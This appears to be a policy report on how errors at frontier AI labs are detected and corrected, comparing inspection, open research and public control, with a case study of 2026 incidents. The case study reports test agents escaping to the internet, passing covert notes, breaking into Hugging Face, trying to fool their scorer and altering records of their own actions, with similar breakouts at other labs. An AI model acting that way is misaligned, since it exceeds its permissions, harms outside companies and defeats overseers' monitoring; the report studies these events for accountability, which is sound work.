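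Thompson's dilemma fits the pathogen result well, since publishing it could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. It fits commercial secrets less well, because if a lab publishes how much computing power it has bought, its rivals may benefit but the safety policy still works. Anthropic names both kinds of information in one sentence, but withholding each needs its own justification. A legislature might reasonably protect trade secrets to encourage invention. That purpose is economic, though, and citizens could want different rules when the secret concerns a danger to them.

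Mokrosinska isn't satisfied with Thompson's argument either. He claimed that the same values support both secrecy and openness, but his case for openness rests on accountability, and she finds that neither of his conditions for secrecy does. She argues that both get their justification from lawmaking. People disagree about what they need to know, so a legislature has to settle it, and a freedom-of-information law that defines what citizens may see also defines what officials may withhold. If she is right, a secret gets much of its legitimacy from the public process that set its limits. A redaction policy that a lab writes for itself hasn't gone through such a process, even if the policy is sensible.

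Critics worry most about whether the public can trust the inspectors. If an inspector approves every lab, the labs may all be good, or the inspector may have grown too friendly with bad ones. The public sees only the approvals and can't tell which. Wills lists the ways this could go wrong, including deference to an industry that pays far better than government. He also admits, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, that supervisors have real power with "(at times) limited accountability or oversight", though he thinks they often use it effectively.

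Banking offers some support for both sides. Examiners have supervised banks for generations, mostly without incident. But *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with the spring of 2023, when American regulators closed First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. These were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in the country's history by nominal assets, and all three banks had supervisors. Hill adds that after a crisis people often accuse bank regulators of being too close to the banks.

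Chinen's main example is more troubling because the hidden evidence was wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had ties to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. The public could debate these claims but couldn't check them, and both turned out to be false. Chinen advises asking hard questions of anyone who invokes secrecy, and heavily discounting that justification if the answers are poor.

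More inspectors help somewhat. NASA has a separate team check software that astronauts' lives depend on, with its own managers and budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same independence for AI supervisors, and would also make them record each decision not to act, so that a later reviewer could find warnings they hadn't acted on. But they also write that "there is no last checker, only the next one". That seems right, and it means confidential inspection always leaves the inspectors' own errors harder to correct than the labs'.

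### Open research

Labs could publish how they train and test their models and release the weights, which would remove the need to trust an inspector. Merton and Popper both thought science worked because any competent person could check a result, and this would be the nearest equivalent for AI. A researcher with the weights can run the model on her own machines for as long as she likes, examine its internal activity and retrain it to see what changes. She also keeps her access even if her findings embarrass the lab.

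Taiwan's government has tried something similar with public information. According to Stanger, Audrey Tang, the country's first digital minister, borrowed Wikipedia's approach of publishing openly, letting people verify the material together, and recording every change so that errors can be reversed quickly. Tang says trust in the government rose from about 9% in 2014 to more than 70% in 2020. A lot else happened in Taiwan in those years, so the figures are weak evidence about any one method.

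Open research is good at detecting faults in a finished model because the weights show what training produced. This gives critics solid evidence to contest the lab's claims about the model. Open research is much less help with the lab's earlier decisions, since weights don't show who approved an internal deployment, which tests the lab skipped, or which incident it filed as minor.

Open release can also make the remedy harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a comparison with carmakers, which must be able to find and recall the cars they sold. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and there is no longer a single company where a supervisor could be stationed to oversee the model. Supporters of open release could answer that other people can repair an open model without waiting for the lab, as programmers do with open-source software. That works for users who want the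 repair, but someone who downloaded the model because of the flaw will keep the old copy.

The core of the misuse objection is that open release makes frontier models even harder to regulate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gave three reasons why they are already hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities are difficult to keep from spreading. With open release, a lab might discover a dangerous ability only after it has lost control of the weights. Stanger, who generally favours openness, accepts this point. She would leave ordinary capabilities open to everyone and require proof of identity and location for the most dangerous ones. A lab can enforce that requirement on its own servers, but once it releases the weights, it can check only the people who download them directly, not those who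 later receive copies.

It is also unclear who would pay to train models whose weights are given away. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion (an invented figure) training a model and then releases the weights. A competitor can sell access to the same model while charging only for the computers that run it, and the lab has no obvious way to earn back its $10 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale is unlikely to give away its best model. It might release older ones, which would protect most of its income, but critics would then be studying a model the lab had already replaced.

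A rival country could download the weights too. Stanger replies that China, as an authoritarian state, is already built to concentrate power, so the United States can't beat it at centralisation and should instead exploit its own pluralism, which China can't copy without losing control. This may be true over decades, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that a Chinese lab could use an American model the day after its release. Stanger's argument also has to account for Chinese labs releasing open-weight models of their own.

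A lab could keep its weights private and still publish its incident log, the tests it ran, and the name of whoever approved each deployment. This is close to the first step that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask of labs. They concede that it carries some risk, because a record of a decision may describe a weakness, and a public chart of who can stop what also shows an adversary whom to pressure. These documents would probably be more useful than the weights to outsiders trying to correct a lab's decisions.

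### Public control

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Without taking a position on whether the board was right, Landemore and Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that it gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, which they define as "the authority to issue binding orders". Four people had made a decision that affected everyone and had explained it only in the vaguest terms. Landemore and Tasioulas think state regulation is too sluggish to do better. They propose making AI companies accountable to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate.

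Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, agree that the board failed to give its reasons, but they put more weight on who opposed the board. Staff threatened to resign, and investors and partners, above all Microsoft, wanted Altman back. A citizens' assembly would have had a better claim to obedience than four directors, but it would have faced the same threats. Besides legitimacy, it would need legal power over the company and some way to survive a mass resignation.

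Assemblies can work faster than critics assume. When deepfake investment scams spread in Taiwan in 2024, the government recruited 447 citizens by text-message lottery to deliberate online. Stanger reports that nearly nine in ten supported requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content, and that anti-fraud legislation reflected their concerns within months. (Support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the trade-offs.) But these citizens were choosing a general rule, and the government agreed with them and enforced it. An assembly considering whether a lab should start a training run next week would have far less time and would depend on the lab for most of its evidence.

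So far the labs have mostly run consultations. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public views on how AI should behave. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes public deliberation, objects that the teams could only advise and that their work was not connected to the company's release decisions. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and used the results in part of one stage of training. One of the rules was "AI should be more convenient", which the Institute takes as a sign that participants were told too little about the task. Cohen and Suzor describe a general pattern in which companies ask the public quick, narrow questions and then judge for themselves which answers are feasible.

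The Institute also cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who opposes more participation of this kind. He considers it expensive and morally short-sighted, and would rather improve the democratic quality of ordinary administration.

Meta's Oversight Board had more authority than these consultations, but its authority was still limited. A founding member describes its record in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026). The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta and have led it to reverse its decisions. The board's recommendations on wider policy aren't binding, and Meta is the only company that funds it. Stanger notes that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

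Changing who owns a lab would put power inside the company. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests several ways to do this. Staff could hold shares with extra votes, as at the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks, where employee shares carry ten times the votes of common stock. A council of experts and members of the public could have a seat on the board, or a permanent trust could own the company and hold it to a stated purpose. The suggestion most relevant to remedy is a golden share, which would let an outside organisation stop the company if it breaks its mission in specified ways.

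The project acknowledges several drawbacks. Employees with a fortune at stake can't always be relied on to act in the public interest, trusts are hard to finance while a company loses money, and the online marketplace Etsy gave up its public-benefit plans under pressure from investors. The holder of a golden share also has to find out that the company has broken its mission, and can stop a dangerous project only if someone tells her about it in time.

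Cohen and Suzor would give outsiders rights to contest what a company does. They set three conditions: affected people can organise, several partly independent bodies can check one another, and critics have information that doesn't come from the company. Current law meets the first condition poorly, because most appeal routes handle individual complaints, and group lawsuits usually need a recognised legal wrong and often a concrete injury. For the second, they cite drug companies where a production manager needs the chief executive's approval to overrule adverse findings by quality control. They would similarly protect a lab's internal auditors and safety staff from arbitrary dismissal.

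Their best example of contest is Robodebt, an automated scheme the Australian government used to unlawfully demand money from welfare recipients. Complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission all helped to expose it. This strongly supports having many routes, since any one of them might have failed. But exposing the scheme took years, even though the victims knew from the start that something had happened to them.

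State ownership would do the most to close the gap. A government that owned a lab could inspect and stop any of its work, and voters could dismiss the government. This is roughly why Schneier and Sanders want publicly built AI. But state ownership would make one institution the owner, developer and judge, contrary to Cohen and Suzor's second condition. Governments also keep secrets. Stanger describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 under which labs voluntarily give the US government early access to certain models. The National Security Agency picks the models through a classified process, and officials circulated the detailed framework to a handful of companies and won't publish it. By Thompson's test, this is worse than a redacted risk report because the rules for keeping the secret are also secret.

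Stanger would prefer libraries and other local institutions to run their own AI systems. That would give people an alternative to the frontier labs' systems, but it wouldn't show them what the labs were doing. Most proposals for public control share this weakness. They offer a remedy, and sometimes a forum for contesting a lab's decisions, but leave it to others to detect and disclose errors.

### Where the views part

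The three proposals can be combined, and most of their supporters want some mixture. They would still disagree about four things, and there is evidence relevant to each.

1. Whether what matters gets out. A defender of confidential inspection thinks the public mainly needs a sound verdict. An advocate of open research expects errors to hide in whatever supports the verdict. One way to judge between them is to take mistakes that eventually came to light and ask whether an inspector's published summary would have revealed them, or whether someone needed the underlying records.

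2. Whether exposure changes anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal philosopher David Luban's view that officials are most likely to adopt policies that could withstand publicity when they expect the policies to have to. If executives are the same, disclosure does some of the work of a remedy. Advocates of public control doubt it, and the Oversight Board gives them some reason to. The telling cases would be ones in which a lab reversed a decision after publicity although nobody had the power to make it.

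3. Whether inspectors can speak freely. Anthropic concedes, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there are no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report what they find, and no settled way to fund them. Government employment doesn't solve this by itself. In Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asks regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for bank examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Those examiners have every legal power that AI evaluators lack, and their superiors can still raise the bar for using it.

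4. Whether all this happens in time. Just Security's contributor considers a body that only reviews harm after the event "structurally too slow for AI". Inspectors inside a lab can start earliest, whereas open research on a model has to wait for its release, and an assembly needs weeks or months to deliberate. A rule agreed in advance could save time, as when a stock exchange halts trading after prices move by a set amount. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each lab to publish which checks it must finish before it takes the next major step. Somebody would still have to judge whether the lab had finished them, and they would give that job to the supervisor.

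## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, from first sign to response

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got onto the internet, against OpenAI's rules, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one.) Nobody had told the agents to do this. The companies involved have published enough to trace the error from detection to remedy and see where outsiders got involved.

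OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had left off some of their usual safeguards to measure this accurately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They shared what they found by leaving notes for one another on an internal service, and looked for help on other companies' systems. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a government test before release would not have covered it.

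The last column below counts days from 26 May, the approximate date on which OpenAI's staff first saw something wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | 0 |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI, and staff advise that the test can continue | 32 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | 40 |
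| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | 42 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing who was responsible | 51 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 56 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last active copy from the prototype's model family | 64 |
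| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | 92 |

### Three warnings before the break-in

After the sighting in late May, the agents carried on for another month. When the security tool raised its alarm on 27 June, on-call staff correctly concluded that agents in a hacking test were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI discloses this advice in its technical report of 26 August, but the timeline in its blog post of the same day has no entry for 27 June.

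The third warning came on 4 July, when heavy use by the agents crashed the service. After finding that agents had gained administrator control, staff closed off the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response hadn't known about the first board or understood its significance, although the staff on call had identified it eight days earlier.

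OpenAI's staff detected the problem three times, but none of the warnings led to a lasting stop. On 27 June they had two weeks before agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, which was enough time to stop a test. Nobody outside the company knew about the alarm, so nobody outside could have challenged the staff's advice. A supervisor with access to OpenAI's security alerts might have overruled them, or might have agreed with them because they knew the systems better.

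OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run that software on these tests. It believes the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the estimate may be generous because OpenAI writes that it improved its monitors using hindsight from the investigation. The June alarm also came well before that, and staff let the test continue.

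### Who told the public, and how much

The public first learned of the break-ins from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July. The company reported that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production systems and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. Its own security software had flagged the intrusion. It had contacted law enforcement but didn't know whose model was behind the attack. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked their requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model running on their own computers. Supporters of open release can fairly cite this, since the victim of a lab's mistake investigated it with a model that no lab could restrict.

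OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its internal network. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident. This investigation seems to be what Rosenbacke and colleagues call a July audit. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

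Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) concluded that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI would probably have found out anyway, because its own alarm led it to the stolen credentials. But Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. OpenAI deserves credit for speaking up within a day of making the connection, but this is little evidence of how it handles a mistake that no outsider could discover.

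The takeover of its internal service in early July is a better guide to that. OpenAI responsibly told the maker of the affected software on 6 July, but didn't tell the public. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company described the episode about a month later, at the Black Hat security conference. By then the Hugging Face incident was already news. Companies have good reasons not to publicise a security flaw before it is fixed, but they could still announce that agents had escaped their restrictions.

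The first announcement from OpenAI (2026) was also incomplete. It left out the sighting in May, the alarm in June and the outage in July, and it described the main model as "pre-release". A week later OpenAI clarified that the model was an internal prototype, and added that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. The advice to let the test continue became public only on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement.

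OpenAI also changed its view of the incident. It first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Treating the break-in as a security issue leads people to look for the security hole and close it. OpenAI did roughly this on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found another hole within two days.

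### The search at other labs

Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four break-ins by its Claude models. It disclosed the first of them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's own disclosure. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic writes that the models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which don't include one that British government testers reported.

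Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). One company's disclosure helped expose an industry-wide problem in about two months, without a regulator having to order a search. This is good evidence for trusting labs to learn from each other.

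But Anthropic's four break-ins had apparently gone unnoticed in its own records until then. OpenAI's agents happened to attack a company skilled enough to catch them, and a smaller victim might have noticed nothing. Four cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000, so a lab that reads a few hundred by hand would almost certainly miss them.

### What METR and the UN panel could examine

OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood works on AI safety. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents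 had used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The access produced findings that nobody could have reached from OpenAI's announcements. In July OpenAI had written that its models were after test solutions. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. It also found that agents had made small alterations to the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. (The agents had in fact misunderstood the scorer. They already had answers it would have accepted, so the attack gained them nothing.)

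OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, could redact any non-public information, and limited how much raw reasoning METR could quote. But it did more than the terms required when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, inviting them back twice and giving them more data. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable".

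METR's staff also worried that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR didn't examine OpenAI's response, which is the main gap for anyone interested in error correction. Its scope excluded the training incidents in May, OpenAI's investigation and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. METR could explain why agents joined the attack, but it had no mandate to find out why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which OpenAI was still reviewing in late August. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had noted in advance that METR would answer a specific set of questions, not carry out a full root-cause investigation. METR wants such investigations to become normal. The Decoder's *After Hugging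 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that labs log every incident of this kind and submit the most serious ones to deeper study.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so it added interpretation but very little new evidence. The panel draws the immediate lesson that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It worries more that agents trained with today's methods may develop their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. It concludes that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones.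 On its web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is a good argument for pooling reports, but the panel made no recommendations.

Four days later the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on the panel, after *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported the panel's links to donors who had financed AI companies. Those links don't make the panel's conclusions wrong, but doubts about its independence damage it more than they would a body with its own evidence, because it was supposed to provide independent judgment of evidence that came mostly from others.

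Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that talk of misaligned agents distracts investigators from managers' decisions. They point out that nearly everything the public knows about the break-ins comes from OpenAI's report and conference talk, METR's report, and a technical timeline from Hugging Face. They see no evidence that the agents were beyond OpenAI's control. They are right that people chose to loosen the safeguards and restart the tests, but the models' training matters too. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run, and that the training then reinforced the habit. To hold managers responsible for that reinforcement, investigators will need the training records as well as the security logs.

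### Reports to authorities, and penalties

Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack to law enforcement. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face, the software maker and other affected parties, but doesn't mention contacting any government agency. It is unclear whether any law required it to notify one. California already requires frontier labs to report some critical safety incidents to the state, but most of the reportable categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that the break-in would unquestionably have been a crime if a person had done it, and that the law has not yet adapted to cases where an AI does it.

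The federal law that OpenAI proposed in June might not have covered the break-in, since its duty to report incidents would apply only to deployed models. One of the two models in the break-in was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, but the tests ran it without its usual protections. The other was the prototype. A lab's lawyers could reasonably argue that neither was a deployed model.

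Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. By 3 November, 161 days after the first sighting, Nguyen and colleagues could list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC and a group of state attorneys general, as well as separate state inquiries in Florida, Montana, Alabama and California. They mention no penalty and no order requiring OpenAI to change anything. The inquiries may still lead to both, and investigators can demand answers that METR could not.

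### What changed

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the prototype by 25 July, except for the stray copy from the same model family that it found four days later. It also paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. OpenAI chose these measures itself, and they were more drastic than any remedy an outside institution had imposed on a frontier lab over safety.

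OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it gives a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol access to tools during training or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule directly addresses the failure on 27 June, when the alarm was real and staff had correctly identified its source. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

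Public policy has changed much less. The incident contributed to calls in September for slower development. The leading labs promised to let evaluators work inside them, but these promises were voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues report that third-party researchers or the other companies involved have since disclosed at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI. OpenAI can revise its new 30-minute rule at any time, and outsiders can check whether staff follow it only if the company gives them access.

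## What the labs publish and what they withhold

In 2020 OpenAI still published a paper explaining how it built GPT-3, a leading language model. The paper gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), the sources of its training text and the computing power used to train it. This openness let outsiders catch mistakes. OpenAI researchers had also published formulas for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that the formulas were inaccurate, and that labs were building models that were too big and training them on too little text.

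OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, is usually taken to mark the change. OpenAI published many test results in it but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Withholding these facts is now normal among frontier labs. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and xAI no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

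Labs that release their models' weights also withhold information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The four highest-scoring models in Mozilla's September comparison were closed, so the models that outsiders can inspect are somewhat weaker than the best ones.

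### The documents labs publish now

Labs began to publish more about safety while publishing less about how they build models. The public record now consists mainly of five kinds of document.

| Document | Who chooses the contents | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The lab | Test results on a released model, if the lab shares its code and prompts |
| Safety framework | The lab, subject to some legal minimums | Changes in the wording, but rarely whether staff follow it |
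| Risk report | The lab, which can redact it | The reasoning; the evidence only if the lab grants access |
| Research paper | The lab | Results that others can repeat on models they have |
| Incident notice | The lab, unless a victim publishes first | Events that somebody else also recorded |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies test their main models extensively but seldom publish enough of the method for others to reproduce the results. This makes it harder to check system cards, which should be the easiest disclosures to check because anyone with access to a released model can test it. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

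In a safety framework, a lab lists the abilities it would consider dangerous and the safeguards it would add if a model had them. Anyone can compare an old version of the framework with a new one, which is how critics noticed Anthropic's changes in May 2025. But the lab decides whether a model has any of these abilities, usually from tests that only its own staff have seen in full.

Readers of a risk report depend on the outside reviewers a lab gives access to, who may not be free to share what they saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative.

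Incident notices are easiest to check when the incident reached another company. Hugging Face had its own logs of the July break-in, so it could check OpenAI's account against them. OpenAI also posts short reports on individual cases of misbehaviour by its models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to one about the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July. Only OpenAI has records of that intrusion, so readers cannot check its account.

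### Scoring companies on openness

Researchers mainly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company on 100 questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 questions concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. For example, one question is whether the company discloses the computing power used in the final training run, and another is whether anyone reviews the model before deployment.

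Companies can submit a report answering the questions. If a company doesn't, the researchers search public documents for the answers. Two researchers score each answer separately (they agreed 89% of the time), and the company then has a week to respond. These exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The thirteen companies averaged 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into their models.

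The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply. Part of the fall probably comes from a harder test. The researchers kept nine of the old questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and revised the rest. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities with a phrase as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

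The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting them. Companies often disclose unpublished information in these reports, so refusing to prepare one can lower a company's score even if its public documents are no worse than before.

Rankings are better evidence of change than the average score, because every company faced the same new questions. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. A few companies also stopped disclosing specific facts they had disclosed before, which the new questions can't explain.

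Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reward for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses do considerably better. This fits the argument that customers who must defend their own decisions will pay for openness, although OpenAI and Anthropic also have many business customers and remain in the middle group.

The index measures disclosure, not safety. A lab could in principle score very well while taking terrible risks, as long as it described them.

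### Models that only the staff use

The index scores each company on a flagship model it has released, so outsiders would learn little from even a perfect score about a model that only the company's staff use. Unreleased models and internal deployment are the largest gap in the public record, because a lab has no launch to announce, no customers to inform and often no system card to write.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do a lab's most sensitive work, such as research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining infrastructure. It includes models that the public can also use, because the risk comes from a model's job inside the lab. A misaligned or compromised model in one of these jobs could distort safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or poison the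 training data of its successor. An evaluator who tested only the successor might find the damage but be unable to tell where it came from.

California law and the EU's code of practice both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts a lab should disclose about it. They propose questions in four areas:

1. Abilities. How does the internal model differ from the public ones, and what share of the lab's internal computing goes to it?
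2. Use. Which tasks does it do, and does it usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review?
3. Safeguards. What monitoring is in place, and has the lab tried to get the model to fool it?
4. Governance. Which uses does the lab forbid, who has access, and what will it do if the model behaves badly?

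Labs would report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Charnock and colleagues accept that some disclosures would have downsides. Rivals could learn a lab's research strategy, and news that one lab had moved much of its computing to internal research might push others to do the same. A detailed account of the monitors could help a misaligned model evade them. Labs would therefore publish summaries and send the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. Some facts, such as which model family an internal model belongs to, could go to regulators and auditors first and to the public after a short delay.

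Labs already release a little of this information. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development, and that staff using a preview reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. OpenAI has written that researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug Codex's own training.

A lab could publish a summary as bland as "we use our models for coding assistance" and technically comply. Numbers would be harder to fudge. Suppose a lab reported in March that experts had reviewed 90% of changes to its training pipeline, and in June that they had reviewed 40%. Anyone could see that oversight had loosened, but a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a model, so labs could probably make figures like these public.

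The proposal might also have missed the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing that model rather than using it for sensitive work. A definition covering every model with access to tools, whatever the lab was doing with it, would be safer but would require more reporting.

Data from inside the labs can also show where outsiders overestimate AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. Forecasters often describe a model's ability by the length of task it can finish, measured in human working time. For tasks that models finish 80% of the time, Naam found that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison is only as reliable as the companies' own measurements, but before they published them,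 critics had very little to compare the forecasts with.

### Checking the pace of progress from 13 numbers

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining loss, and outsiders had drawn an important conclusion from it within two days. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

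loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over N pieces of text

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it would be 2, meaning the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better for both.

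OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted labs to compare their models on this measure and base shared safety standards on it. He admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for common measures mattered more.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. They plotted 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, and fitted two straight lines joined at the point where the trend changed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, and

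0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

so it has been falling about seven times faster. To put the figures another way, the typical probability that a new model gives to the correct next piece of text had been rising by about 2% a year, and is now rising by about 17%. Nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated this a week earlier.

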